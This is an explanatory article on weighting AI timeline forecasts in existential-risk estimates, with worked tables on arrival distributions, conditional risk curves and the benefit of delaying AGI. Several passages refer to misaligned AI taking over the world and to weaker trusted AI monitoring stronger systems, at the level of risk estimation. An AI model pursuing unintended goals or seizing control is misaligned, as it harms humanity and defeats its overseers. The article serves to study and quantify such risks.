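# How to weight AI timeline forecasts in existential risk estimates

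## What timeline forecasts and risk estimates measure

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, most often artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. An existential risk estimate is a probability that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent loss. Researchers, funders and officials who plan around advanced AI usually need both, because the danger depends on when it arrives and how badly things might go afterward.

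People tend to encounter timeline forecasts and risk estimates separately. Suppose a grant-maker thinks AGI will probably arrive in the early 2030s and also puts the risk at "10% this century". To combine them, she might multiply the 10% by the chance that AGI arrives at all, or assign most of it to the early 2030s, where her forecast peaks. She cannot tell whether either step is right until she knows which event the forecast is about and what the 10% already includes.

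### Milestones and arrival distributions

A timeline forecast estimates when a particular event, its milestone, will happen, and even a single forecaster will give different dates for different milestones. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses two. An "Automated Coder" exists once an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. A "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At the start of 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and member of the project, gave a 50% chance each to an Automated Coder arriving by late 2029 and a Top-Expert-Dominating AI by December 2030.

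Some milestones are vague on purpose. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Toby Ord (2026) forecasts "transformative AI", which he loosely describes as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if it pursued goals its makers did not intend) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. He also mentions the point at which AI has made half of all people permanently unemployable. A commenter on the essay's LessWrong copy found it plausible that the power to take over would come years after the other two developments, and thought that a principled forecast would need three distinct, though dependent, distributions. In the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of the essay, Ord agreed that his examples could occur at different times. But he wants to know by when people must have solved alignment or paused development,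 and a more precise milestone would not tell him. If he forecast the year in which AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, he would still have to work out how that year relates to the deadline. He would also be distracted by how hard the last 1% of jobs is to automate, when people may reserve some of those jobs for humans for reasons of legal responsibility.

An estimate of the probability of catastrophe "given AGI" needs a timeline forecast that uses the same definition of AGI. Someone who pairs it with a forecast of automated coding gets the timing wrong by however long it takes to get from automated coding to AGI.

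A full forecast of any milestone is an arrival distribution, which gives a probability for each period in which the milestone could arrive and a probability that it never will. These probabilities add up to 100%. The cumulative probability by a date is the sum of the probabilities for the periods up to that date. The median is the date at which the cumulative probability reaches 50%, and the mode is the single period with the highest probability. An 80% interval runs from the date at which the cumulative probability is 10% to the date at which it is 90%.

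The hazard rate is less familiar. It is the probability that the milestone arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Write p(t) for the share of year t, and F(t−1) for the cumulative probability by the end of the year before. Then

h(t) = p(t) / (1 − F(t−1)).

If a forecaster gives 10% to 2030 and 50% to all earlier years, the hazard rate for 2030 is 10/50, or 20%, because the 10% is divided by the 50% probability remaining at the start of 2030.

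### Why no single year sums up a forecast

Kokotajlo has published his distribution for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and Ord uses it to show how much a single year leaves out. The mode is 2028. Yet Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then, so on his own view the most likely year will probably pass without the event. His median is 2030, and his 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. (He moved the median about a year and a half earlier in April 2026; the older figures serve here as an example of a shape.)

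Ord also splits the distribution by US presidential term. The first two columns below follow from his split, and the last two from applying the hazard formula to it.

| Period | Share of probability | Cumulative by the end | Chance if AGI has not come before | Average hazard rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term, to January 2029 | 28% | 28% | 28% | about 11% |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 63% | 35/72 = 49% | about 15% |
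| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 76% | 13/37 = 35% | about 10% |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 100% | | |

In January 2029, 72 points of probability remain, and four years later 37 remain. The fraction left is 37/72, or 0.514, and its fourth root is 0.847, so the remaining probability falls by an average of about 15% per year during the 2029–2033 term. The current term had roughly 2.8 years left when the essay came out in March 2026. Since 0.72 to the power 1/2.8 is 0.89, the yearly rate for that period is about 11%.

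The most likely year, 2028, falls in the current term, but the next term is more likely overall because it has four full years at nearly 9 points each, while the current one had fewer than three years left, at about 10 points each. A mode depends on how wide the forecaster makes the periods, which is a poor property for a number that newspapers print as a prediction.

The median does not depend on the periods, but it hides the spread. Ord points out that almost everyone would take "4 years" to mean "between 3 and 5 years", but Kokotajlo allows a 10% chance that AGI arrives within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 25. An average date is also a poor summary, because a small chance of a very late arrival makes it much later, and it does not exist if the forecaster gives any probability to "never". Ord suggests that a policy-maker who understood the distribution would conclude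 that AGI might come anywhere from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance of falling outside that range.

The long right tail exists because an event can be delayed indefinitely but cannot arrive earlier than today. A reader in the Forum discussion compared it to planning a project. The listed steps add up to four months, but the reader's realistic estimate is six because unforeseen delays will come up.

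Confusing the mode with the median has already misled the press. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress that Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, took its year from his median when they began writing. By publication his median had moved to 2028, though 2027 was still his mode. Other members of the team had later medians, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* described the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast" case, meaning that progress had about a one in five chance of being at least that fast. Early in 2026 several newspapers reported that the group had pushed back its prediction. In the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the forecasters complained that the Washington Post had compared Kokotajlo's old mode with his new median of December 2030. Under the group's convention that a bare year means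 its midpoint, that comparison suggests a delay of about three and a half years, but about one year of that comes from switching statistics, since his median moved by only about two and a half years.

The same forecasters also report an "arrival date with median parameters", which they get by setting every input of their model to its median and running it once. That date can differ considerably from the median of many runs with varying inputs, so it can't substitute for the distribution either.

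### What a risk figure counts

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. This includes futures in which people survive but permanently lose control of their fate, though speakers often don't make clear whether they mean to include those. Fortune (2023) reported an interview with Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning language models, under the heading of AI destroying humanity. In it he gave "maybe" a 50-50 chance of doom shortly after human-level AI, and a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which many or most humans are dead. A table of risk estimates could list either figure as "Christiano's estimate".

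Such figures are informally called "p(doom)". Isaac King argues in *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) that people should stop using the term, partly because nobody knows which probability it refers to. A reader of King's post gave an example in which Alice reports 90%, meaning human disempowerment, and Bob reports 5%, meaning extinction. Bob thinks disempowerment is 95% likely, so he expects it slightly more than Alice does, even though the figure he reports is much lower.

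Even with the outcome fixed, King's list of possible meanings includes death by AI within 5 to 10 years, death by AI within 80 to 200 years, death shortly after AGI "conditional on AGI", and the same for superintelligence. The first two are total risks, which are probabilities of catastrophe that already average over uncertainty about when AGI or superintelligence arrives. They differ in their horizon, the date up to which an estimate counts catastrophes. The last two are conditional risks, which are probabilities of catastrophe given that the milestone is reached in some stated period.

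An invented forecaster, Ines, illustrates how far these measures can diverge even when her beliefs stay the same. She gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, a 40% chance of arriving between 2036 and 2100, and a 20% chance of arriving later or never. If AGI arrives, whatever the date, she thinks there is a 12.5% chance of an existential catastrophe. For simplicity, we assume that AI causes no such catastrophe without AGI, and that any catastrophe follows AGI almost at once.

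| What Ines might mean by "p(doom)" | Working | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2035 | 40% × 12.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | (40% + 40%) × 12.5% | 10% |
| Catastrophe given AGI | 12.5%, with no arrival probability | 12.5% |

A listener who heard the 5% from one person and the 12.5% from another would suppose that they disagreed.

The assumption about speed matters most for near horizons. If catastrophe takes five years to unfold, only AGI that arrives by the end of 2030 can cause one by the end of 2035. If Ines gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, her risk estimate for 2035 falls from 5% to 20% × 12.5%, or 2.5%. Her estimate for 2100 barely changes, because she gives AGI little chance of arriving in the last five years of the century. In older scenarios, AI became overwhelmingly powerful soon after AGI, so nearly all the risk fell within a few years of arrival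 and the delay made little difference. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum's discussion of *Stop talking about p(doom)* observed that people now worry about a much wider range of threats.

Another commenter in that discussion described people who doubt that current language models will lead to AGI but expect AGI to be hard to align. Such a person might give AGI a 3% chance by 2030 and an 80% chance by 2100, with a 50% risk of existential catastrophe if AGI is built. Their total risk estimate is then 1.5% by 2030 and 40% by 2100, so whether they count as a sceptic or a pessimist depends on the horizon.

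The beliefs behind a total risk estimate can't be worked out from the total alone. Ines reaches 10% by 2100 from an 80% chance of AGI by then and a 12.5% conditional risk. Her colleague Tom also reports 10%, but from a 20% chance of AGI and a 50% conditional risk. If both learned for certain that AGI would arrive before 2100, and this didn't change their conditional risks, Ines's estimate would rise to 12.5% and Tom's to 50%.

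The grant-maker's "10% risk this century" looks like a total risk through 2100. *The Precipice*, Ord's earlier book on existential risk, gave its estimates in that form, and readers may have picked up the habit there. If her 10% is a total, it already allows for the chance that AGI does not arrive by 2100, so she should not multiply it by the probability that AGI does. She does need to multiply if she took the figure from someone who meant "given AGI". The wording doesn't show which was meant, so she would do well to ask.

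A risk estimate also depends on what people do about the danger, though this condition usually goes unstated. In a thread reproduced in *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, objects that a useful figure would be "action-conditional". Ines's 12.5% could be an average of 5% if governments regulate AI effectively and 20% if they do not, with even odds between the two. That average is a legitimate probability, but a government deciding whether to regulate needs the two separate figures.

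### Three meanings of "weight"

People who argue about these estimates often say that short timelines deserve "more weight". They may be answering any of three questions, each of which requires a different calculation.

In one sense, the weight on a period is the probability that AGI arrives during it. Ines gives 40% to the years up to 2035. If she raises that to 50%, she must take ten percentage points from later years or from "never". Only evidence about when AGI will arrive can justify the change.

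One way to weight forecasts is by how much one trusts the person or method behind each, based on a track record or a better argument. Suppose Ines gives 40% to arrival by 2035, another forecaster gives 20%, and an onlooker trusts Ines three times as much. The onlooker's weights are 0.75 and 0.25, and the pooled probability is 0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 20%, or 35%. Ord thinks lasting disagreement among experts calls for a broad distribution, and he suggests that a weighted mixture of three well-known forecasts from 2023 would be a reasonable choice.

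A planner may care more about early AI arrival because her work would do more good in that case, which forecasters call leverage. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying to Ord in the Forum discussion, put perhaps a 25% chance on the full automation of AI research and development within two and a half years, but still thought that most people should focus on short timelines, in part because of leverage. Ord suspects that much apparent disagreement about dates arises because some people talk about the next few years, when arrival would matter so much, and others reply that a later date is more probable. Both claims can be consistent with a single probability distribution.

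Suppose an hour of Ines's work does three times as much good if AGI arrives by 2035 as it does otherwise. Her decision weights, probability times leverage, are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for arrival by 2035 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for everything else. Arrival by 2035 therefore gets two thirds of the total weight, which may be a sensible guide to where she should look for projects. But if she mistook the two thirds for a probability and multiplied it by her conditional risk, she would report an 8.3% chance of catastrophe by 2035 instead of the 5% her beliefs support.

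## How arrival dates and conditional risk combine into one estimate

Ines could calculate the risk by 2100 with one multiplication because she thought AGI would be equally dangerous whenever it arrived. Many forecasters think the danger depends on the date, usually because later arrival would leave more time for safety research. They have to multiply the probability that AGI arrives in each period by the risk if it arrives then, and add up the results.

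### Adding up the periods

In an illustrative forecast with invented numbers, AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2100, with most of that probability before 2035. The conditional risk falls from 20% for the earliest arrivals to 5% for the latest. The example assumes that AI causes no existential catastrophe without AGI, and that any catastrophe happens within the period in which AGI arrives.

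| AGI arrives in | Probability of arrival | Conditional risk | Contribution to total risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 25% | 20% | 5.00 points |
| 2030–2034 | 30% | 15% | 4.50 points |
| 2035–2049 | 20% | 10% | 2.00 points |
| 2050–2099 | 15% | 5% | 0.75 points |
| Later or never | 10% | outside the horizon | 0 |
| Sum | 100% | | 12.25% |

The entries in the last column can be added because each covers different futures. If 10,000 possible futures followed the table's proportions, AGI would arrive in 2027–2029 in 2,500 of them, and a fifth of those, or 500, would end in catastrophe. The next three periods add 450, 200 and 75 catastrophes, for a total of 1,225, or a 12.25% risk from arrivals before 2100. Arrivals before 2035 contribute 9.5 of those percentage points. They make up 55% of the arrival probability but about 78% of the risk, because the conditional risks are highest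 in those years.

For any number of periods, write p₁, p₂ and so on for the probabilities of arrival, and R₁, R₂ and so on for the conditional risks. Then

Total risk = p₁R₁ + p₂R₂ + … + pₙRₙ.

The probability that AGI first arrives in a given period, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if it arrives in that period, is the probability that both happen. These products can be added across periods because AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so no outcome is counted twice. This is the law of total probability.

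The formula holds even if the risk depends on when AGI arrives. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which divides existential risk by whether a civilisation-scale AI catastrophe happens first, notes that its own products don't require independence either. Averaging the risks before weighting them gives the wrong total. The four conditional risks in the table have a plain average of 12.5%, and 90% of that is 11.25%, a full point too low. The plain average weights 2030–2034 and 2050–2099 equally, although AGI is twice as likely to arrive in the earlier period. The correct average weights each risk by its arrival probability and comes to 12.25/90, or 13.6%, which is the risk given that AGI arrives before 2100.

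The periods must also cover every possibility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that a forecaster can drop a branch only by explicitly assuming its probability is zero. In the table, the "later or never" row adds nothing because the horizon is 2100 and AI does no existential harm without AGI. Without the horizon, AGI arriving after 2100 would also count. If that row's entire 10% stood for late arrival at a 5% conditional risk, it would add 0.5 percentage points and bring the total to 12.75%.

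The estimate should also include human extinction that AI weaker than AGI helps to cause. If that happened in 2031, AGI would never arrive, so that future belongs in the last row. A forecaster who thought 2% of the futures in that row ended this way before 2100 would add 10% × 2%, or 0.2 percentage points, to the estimate.

### A worked case from 2022

Eli Lifland, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, did this calculation with his own estimates in *Forecasting thread* (2022), an online discussion of how AI risk varies with timelines. For each arrival period, he gave a rough probability of arrival and a conditional risk.

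| AGI arrives | Lifland's arrival probability | Lifland's conditional risk | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1% | 65% | 0.65 points |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8% | 60% | 4.80 points |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28% | 55% | 15.40 points |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25% | 50% | 12.50 points |
| After 2060 | 38% | 45% | 17.10 points |
| Sum | 100% | | 50.45% |

Lifland had started from an overall risk of about 50%, so he used the sum to check whether his beliefs were consistent, and they were. If the products had added up to 35%, he would have had to change his overall figure, his arrival dates or his conditional risks.

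Lifland did not define AGI in his answer. When a reader asked whether his numbers implied that misaligned AGI would necessarily cause an existential catastrophe, he said he hadn't meant this. He thought people would very likely have to solve alignment at some point, but he was not confident that the first misaligned AGI would be enough to cause a catastrophe, especially on a weak definition of AGI. His 60% for 2025 to 2030 is therefore best read as the chance that AGI arriving in those years eventually leads to an existential catastrophe, perhaps through a later and stronger system.

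His table has no row for "never", so either he assumed that AGI would arrive eventually or he included "never" in the last row. The choice has a modest effect on the total. If 8 of the 38 percentage points after 2060 stood for "never", and AI did no existential harm in those futures, the total would fall by 8% × 45%, or 3.6 points, to 46.85%.

The same check reveals a mismatch in another set of estimates from that year. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, says that the risk this century from artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than the best human minds in practically every field) depends on how likely it is to arrive and how likely a catastrophe is afterwards. He accepts Ord's 10% for the century as reasonable if superintelligence will probably arrive by 2100. He also guesses that superintelligence created in 2022 would carry a 50% risk, and that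 each further year of alignment research would lower this by about one percentage point. The forecasts he collects include a median of 2040 for transformative AI, from Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy.

The three estimates are inconsistent if transformative AI and superintelligence are treated as the same milestone. On McAleese's curve, arrival by 2040 carries a risk of at least 50 − 18, or 32%. A 50% chance of arrival by then therefore contributes at least 16 points, which exceeds the 10% estimate for the whole century. McAleese calls his 50% very uncertain and wants only the right order of magnitude, since he is comparing AI with dangers thousands of times smaller. The difference between 10% and 16% doesn't matter for that comparison, but it is too large for estimating how a change in timelines affects the risk.

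### How far a change of dates can move the total

Lifland's weights add up to 100%, so his total is a weighted average of his five conditional risks. A weighted average cannot exceed its highest component: if every conditional risk is 65% or less, the sum of the products is at most 65% of the sum of the weights, which is 65%. For the same reason it can't fall below 45%. As long as he kept his risk curve and assumed that AGI would arrive eventually, no change of dates could have taken Lifland's total outside the range from 45 to 65%. (The top of the range is now 60%, because 2025 has come and gone.)

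The bounds apply to risk given that AGI eventually arrives. If it may never arrive, the total risk can fall as low as zero. In the illustrative forecast, the conditional risks run from 5 to 20% and AGI has a 90% chance of arriving before 2100. Depending on how that 90% is divided among the four periods, the total can be anywhere from 4.5 to 18%.

Forecasts of arrival dates have moved much earlier since 2022. In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Lifland said that when *AI 2027* came out, basically all its authors considered 2027 one of the most likely years, or close to the most likely year, for the takeoff it describes. In 2022 he had given the whole period from 2025 to 2030 only 8%.

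Suppose that someone keeps Lifland's old risk curve but assigns 40% to arrival between 2025 and 2030, 35% to 2030–2040, 15% to 2040–2060 and 10% to later years. These weights are invented. The four periods then contribute 24, 19.25, 7.5 and 4.5 points of risk, for a total of 55.25%. This large shift in dates raises the total by less than five points, but it raises the contribution from arrivals before 2030 from 5.45 points to 24.

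A steeper curve gives the dates more influence. Soon after Lifland's post, the forecasting site Metaculus opened a question with almost the same periods, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022), which shows risks of 50, 50, 28, 16 and 15%. The column is headed "My Prediction", so these may not be the community's values, and they serve here only as an example of a steep curve. The last period ends in 2099, but the calculation below also applies its 15% to later arrivals.

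| Risk curve | With Lifland's 2022 arrival weights | With the invented, much earlier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's, from 65 down to 45% | 50.45% | 55.25% |
| Metaculus, from 50 down to 15% | 22.04% | 33.70% |

The bottom left figure is 0.5 + 4 + 7.84 + 4 + 5.7, and the bottom right is 20 + 9.8 + 2.4 + 1.5. The earlier dates add nearly 12 points on the steeper curve but fewer than five on Lifland's. The choice of curve matters more than the dates in both columns, and two people who hold these curves would remain more than 20 points apart even if they agreed on timelines.

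### The continuous form

Periods can be too wide. The illustrative forecast applies one conditional risk to the fifty years from 2050 to 2099, though a forecaster might well distinguish 2052 from 2095. She can use single years instead, or months, and in the limit the sum becomes an integral. Let f(t) be the arrival density, the probability of arrival per year at a time t years from now, and let R(t) be the height of the risk curve at that time. The probability of arrival in a short interval dt is f(t) dt, so

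Total risk by time T = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) R(t) dt.

If the 30% for 2030–2034 is spread evenly, the probability of arrival is 6% in each year. Multiplying that by the 15% conditional risk and adding up the five years gives 4.5 percentage points, as in the table.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a smooth curve for R(t). He sets the probability of catastrophe at launch to p₀e^(−rt), where p₀ is the probability if superintelligence were launched today and r is the rate at which safety work reduces that probability. If safety work removes a fraction g of the remaining risk each year, r = −ln(1 − g). Bostrom treats the launch date as a choice because he is asking how long developers should wait, but a forecaster can combine the same curve with an arrival distribution.

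Suppose the risk today would be 20% and falls by 5% of itself each year, so that r is 0.051. Suppose also that the hazard rate is 10% every year. In continuous time this corresponds to a rate λ of −ln(0.9), or 0.105, and the arrival density is λe^(−λt). The integral over all future dates then has a simple solution:

∫₀^∞ λe^(−λt) × p₀e^(−rt) dt = p₀ × λ/(λ + r) = 20% × 0.105/0.156 ≈ 13.5%.

If the hazard rate λ were 5%, it would equal r, and the total would be 10%, half of today's risk. Slower arrival lowers the total here only because safety work continues in the meantime.

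Reading Bostrom's curve at the average arrival date, instead of computing the integral, underestimates the risk. With a 10% hazard rate, the average wait is 1/0.105, or about 9.5 years, and the curve is at 12.3% by then, more than a percentage point below the correct answer. The curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, so an arrival some years earlier than average raises the risk by more than an equally late arrival lowers it.

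The shortcut of using the risk at the average arrival date works when risk falls in a straight line. McAleese's curve starts at 50% in 2022 and falls one percentage point a year, so it gives 42% for 2030 and 22% for 2050. If arrival is equally likely to be in either year, the risk is 32%, the same as for certain arrival in 2040. But the curve reaches zero in 2072 and stays there. If arrival is equally likely to be in 2030 or 2110, the average date is 2070, when the curve gives 2%, but the actual risk is half of 42%, or 21%.

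McAleese and Bostrom both attach the danger to a single event. McAleese calls superintelligence a "step risk" because the danger spikes during or just after its creation, and contrasts it with "state risks" such as asteroid strikes, which accumulate for as long as people are exposed to them. Bostrom concedes that there may be no single launch date, only a series of advances and deployments, but uses one date to make the structure easier to see. If the danger instead accumulated each year after AGI, R(t) would depend on the horizon, because earlier arrival would leave more years of exposure before 2100.

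### When the dates matter

A risk curve is flat if the conditional risk is the same for every arrival date, as it is for Ines. On Bostrom's curve this happens when safety work makes no progress, so that r is zero and e^(−rt) is always 1. The common risk R then factors out of the sum:

Total risk = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) × R.

Only the overall chance of arrival by the horizon matters. Suppose new evidence moves ten percentage points of the illustrative forecast from 2035–2049 to 2027–2029 and leaves the risk curve unchanged. The table compares the effect under a flat curve, with Ines's 12.5% in every period, and under the original sloped curve.

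| | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after | Sloped curve, before | Sloped curve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from arrivals before 2035 | 6.9% | 8.1% | 9.5% | 11.5% |
| Risk from arrivals before 2100 | 11.25% | 11.25% | 12.25% | 13.25% |
| Risk given arrival before 2100 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 13.6% | 14.7% |

With the flat curve, shorter timelines move the risk earlier. The risk before 2035 rises from 55% × 12.5% to 65% × 12.5%, but the risk in later years falls by the same amount, and the risk given arrival does not change. With the sloped curve, ten percentage points of arrival probability move from a period with a 10% conditional risk to one with 20%, so the risk by 2100 also rises by 10% × (20% − 10%), or one percentage point. In general, moving an amount m of probability from one period to another changes the total by m times the difference between their conditional risks. If later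 arrival were more dangerous, shorter timelines would lower the total.

The effect also depends on where the ten points come from. A forecaster who takes them from "later or never" becomes more confident that AGI will arrive this century. On the flat curve, her risk by 2100 rises from 11.25% to 12.5%, while the risk given arrival stays at 12.5%. On the sloped curve, her risk by 2100 rises by 10% × 20%, or 2 points, from 12.25% to 14.25%. If she reports only that her timelines have "shortened", she could mean either this change or a shift from later in the century, and on the sloped curve this change adds twice as much to the century's risk.

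## How much the risk depends on when AGI arrives

How much a change in AGI timelines affects estimated risk depends on the slope of the curve that plots risk against AGI's arrival date, but hardly anyone has published such a curve. The largest collection comes from a 2022 online thread in which Lifland checked his own calculation, and which also served as a poll.

### The 2022 poll

In the poll, readers of the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong could estimate, from 1 to 99%, how likely an AI-caused existential catastrophe would be if AGI arrived in each of five periods. The site listed the answers by username. Both forums used the same poll, which not everyone realised, and two respondents appear to have voted under two usernames each. We calculated the medians below from the listed answers, counting each of those two people once.

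| AGI arrives | People answering | Median risk | Lowest and highest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 38 | 86% | 3%, 99% |
| 2025 to 2030 | 40 | 72% | 3%, 99% |
| 2030 to 2040 | 41 | 65% | 3%, 96% |
| 2040 to 2060 | 39 | 45% | 2%, 87% |
| After 2060 | 40 | 34% | 2%, 63% |

One of the double voters gave different answers under the two names, and the table keeps the higher ones. Using the lower answers would change only the last median, from 34% to 31%.

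Of the 34 people who answered both the first and the last question, 32 gave a lower risk for AGI after 2060 than for AGI before 2025, so the decline doesn't come from a change in who answered. The size of the drop varied. Greenblatt's answers fell from 73% to 28%, Lifland's from 65% to 45%, and one respondent's from 7% to 4%. Someone who gave that last set of answers could move all her probability of AGI's arrival from before 2025 to after 2060 and lower her total risk estimate by only three percentage points.

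The median risk estimate is 27 percentage points lower if AGI arrives in 2040–2060 than if it arrives in 2025–2030, so moving ten percentage points of arrival probability from the later period to the earlier one would add 2.7 percentage points to the total risk.

These figures are weak evidence of how dangerous AGI is. About 40 people chose to answer, on forums where worry about AI is common, and the poll defined neither AGI nor a date by which the catastrophe had to happen. Their answers for 2030–2040 ranged from 3% to 96%. The figures are somewhat better evidence that delay reduces the risk, since optimists and pessimists agreed on this, though they had probably read many of the same arguments.

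Nobody appears to have repeated the poll, and other forecasts give totals that don't show how the risk varies with AGI's arrival date. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2022) gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 and an 81% chance of transformative AI by then, both assuming no earlier catastrophe. If a takeover requires transformative AI, the risk given arrival by 2100 is roughly 25/81, or 31%, averaged over all arrival dates in the century.

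In February 2026 the organisers of a summit for leaders in existential-risk work asked attendees for the year by which they gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to publication, people with earlier dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was only −0.25. This correlation compares different people, whereas a risk curve shows how one person's estimate of the risk depends on when AGI arrives. Even if every attendee had a flat curve, those with earlier dates might report a higher risk before 2100 because they gave less probability to AGI arriving after then. If every attendee had a steep curve, the correlation could still be weak, because they disagree so much about the overall level of danger.

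### Reasons for and against a falling curve

Lifland explained the gentle slope of his own curve by dividing his roughly 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe according to how people might succeed. Ten of the 50 percentage points come from cases where alignment turns out to be fairly easy and the arrival date hardly matters. Another 20 come from cases where researchers solve it mainly through hard technical work, and he thought extra years would help most there. The last 20 also require companies and governments to coordinate on slowing down. Lifland leaned towards thinking that later arrival would help with coordination because there would be more warning signs first. But he wasn't sure, because by then the leading companies might not care about alignment at all.

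Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) compares futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045, and judges that the risk of AI takeover is probably lower in the later ones. One reason is that more safety work would exist by then. The effective altruism community has grown by 10 to 25% a year, according to the note. If the safety field grew at those rates for the eight years from 2027 to 2035, it would become 2.1 (1.1⁸) to 6 (1.25⁸) times as large.

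A larger field won't necessarily reduce the risk in proportion to its size. McAleese points out that researchers may solve the easy problems first and that each may accomplish less as the field grows. He also expects alignment work to become more useful as superintelligence gets closer, because researchers can experiment on the kind of system that will matter. If most of the useful work happens in the last three years before arrival, a delay from 2027 to 2035 moves those three years to a time when more people and better tools are available, rather than adding eight equally useful years.

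Takeoff, the period in which AI advances from roughly human ability to far beyond it, may also be slower if it starts later. AI can speed up its own development through better software, better chip designs and more chip production, and Forethought expects AI to take over the faster of these processes first. Also, if each gain in intelligence is hard to achieve, AGI arrives later and progress after it is slower. A slow takeoff helps because the most practical safeguards use weaker, trusted AI systems to train and monitor stronger ones, which works less well when ability jumps suddenly.

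But late arrival can also come with a fast takeoff. If a ban stops developers from building AGI while chips and algorithms keep improving, whoever resumes the work can advance abruptly. Bostrom lists such an "overhang" among the ways a pause could backfire. The forecaster therefore needs to know whether AGI is late because it is technically difficult, which suggests a slow takeoff, or because a ban held it back while cheap hardware was available, which suggests a fast one.

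Institutions would also have more time to prepare. By 2035 governments and businesses would have had about a decade of experience with AI at least as capable as today's, and officials might use it to make better decisions. But AI-written propaganda and AI help with making biological weapons would also spread during that decade. Forethought expects the benefits of this wider use to outweigh the harms, but only weakly.

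There are also reasons to expect more risk if AGI arrives later. Today's training methods may be unusually safe, because developers start by training language models on human writing, which gives the models a deep understanding of human values. Forethought suggests that this makes it relatively easy to train them afterwards to act on those values. Training a system to do so would be much harder if it had learned from scratch to win strategy games. AGI that arrives soon will probably come from current methods, but by 2045 developers may be using different ones.

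Forethought calls this the most convincing point on the other side but still thinks later arrival is quite likely safer overall. The point also applies only if the method of building AI changes. If AGI in 2045 still comes from language models, safety researchers will have spent the extra years studying the right kind of system.

If AGI arrives later, more developers may be involved. McAleese argues that as hardware gets cheaper, small teams with no safety staff could afford to build superintelligence, competition would intensify, and regulators would find it harder to keep watch. But he also says that large, well-funded laboratories could stay at the front of hardware development and build superintelligence first. If it were aligned, it might then prevent others from doing harm, though the laboratories' spending could also speed up AI. And if AGI is late because it needs enormous amounts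 of computing power, only a few developers will be able to afford it when it first becomes possible, even if each chip is cheap.

### When delay lowers existential risk from all causes

Other catastrophes can happen while people wait for safer AI. McAleese's 2022 model compares this risk with the benefit of waiting. On his curve, each year of delay lowers AI risk by about one percentage point. He uses the estimates in Ord's *The Precipice* for the dangers that an aligned superintelligence could prevent, such as asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war, climate change and similar threats. Together they add about 0.003% a year, roughly 300 times less than the reduction in AI risk.

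New technologies pose a bigger danger. Ord gives a 1 in 30 chance this century of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 from unforeseen human-made risks and 1 in 50 from other human-made risks. If these are independent, the chance that at least one happens is

1 − (29/30 × 29/30 × 49/50) = 8.4%.

McAleese notes that this figure is close to Ord's 10% estimate for AI. He concludes that delaying AGI lowers total existential risk if the other risks are low or falling, and that developing it faster might lower the total if those risks are rising or higher than AI risk.

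Comparing totals for the century does not settle whether one more year of waiting would help. For that, let R be the AI risk if superintelligence launches now, d the amount by which a year of safety work lowers it, and h the probability that something else causes an existential catastrophe during that year. Suppose, as McAleese does, that a successful launch ends the other risks. Humanity then avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − R by launching now and (1 − h)(1 − R + d) by waiting a year. Waiting is better if

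d > h(1 − R + d).

With McAleese's figures, R is 50% and d is one percentage point. Spreading the 8.4% evenly over the century makes h about 0.09%, so the right-hand side is 0.09% × 51%, or less than 0.05 points. Waiting a year raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 50% to almost 51%. Waiting would still help if safety research were 20 times slower than he guesses.

The benefit would disappear only if h reached about 2% in that year. For example, if the entire 8.4% from the other risks fell within four years, perhaps because dangerous biotechnology suddenly became easy to use, h would average about 2.2%, and delaying superintelligence through those years would slightly raise the overall risk.

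Two researchers at Forethought have guessed how the danger from war, pandemics and other catastrophes varies with the arrival date, assuming that neither AI nor a tiny group of people seizes control. One puts the loss at 3% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027 and 5% if that happens by 2045, and calls these numbers "illegible guesses". The other's figures are 1.5% and 4.5%. The differences are 0.11 to 0.17 percentage points per year of delay, again well below McAleese's one point.

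Delaying AGI reduces existential risk by less as AI becomes safer. On Bostrom's curve, with safety work removing 5% of the remaining AI risk each year, a one-year delay cuts that risk by 1 percentage point when it is 20%, but by only 0.1 points when it is 2%. If other existential risks are 0.09% a year, delay stops reducing total risk once AI risk falls slightly below 2%.

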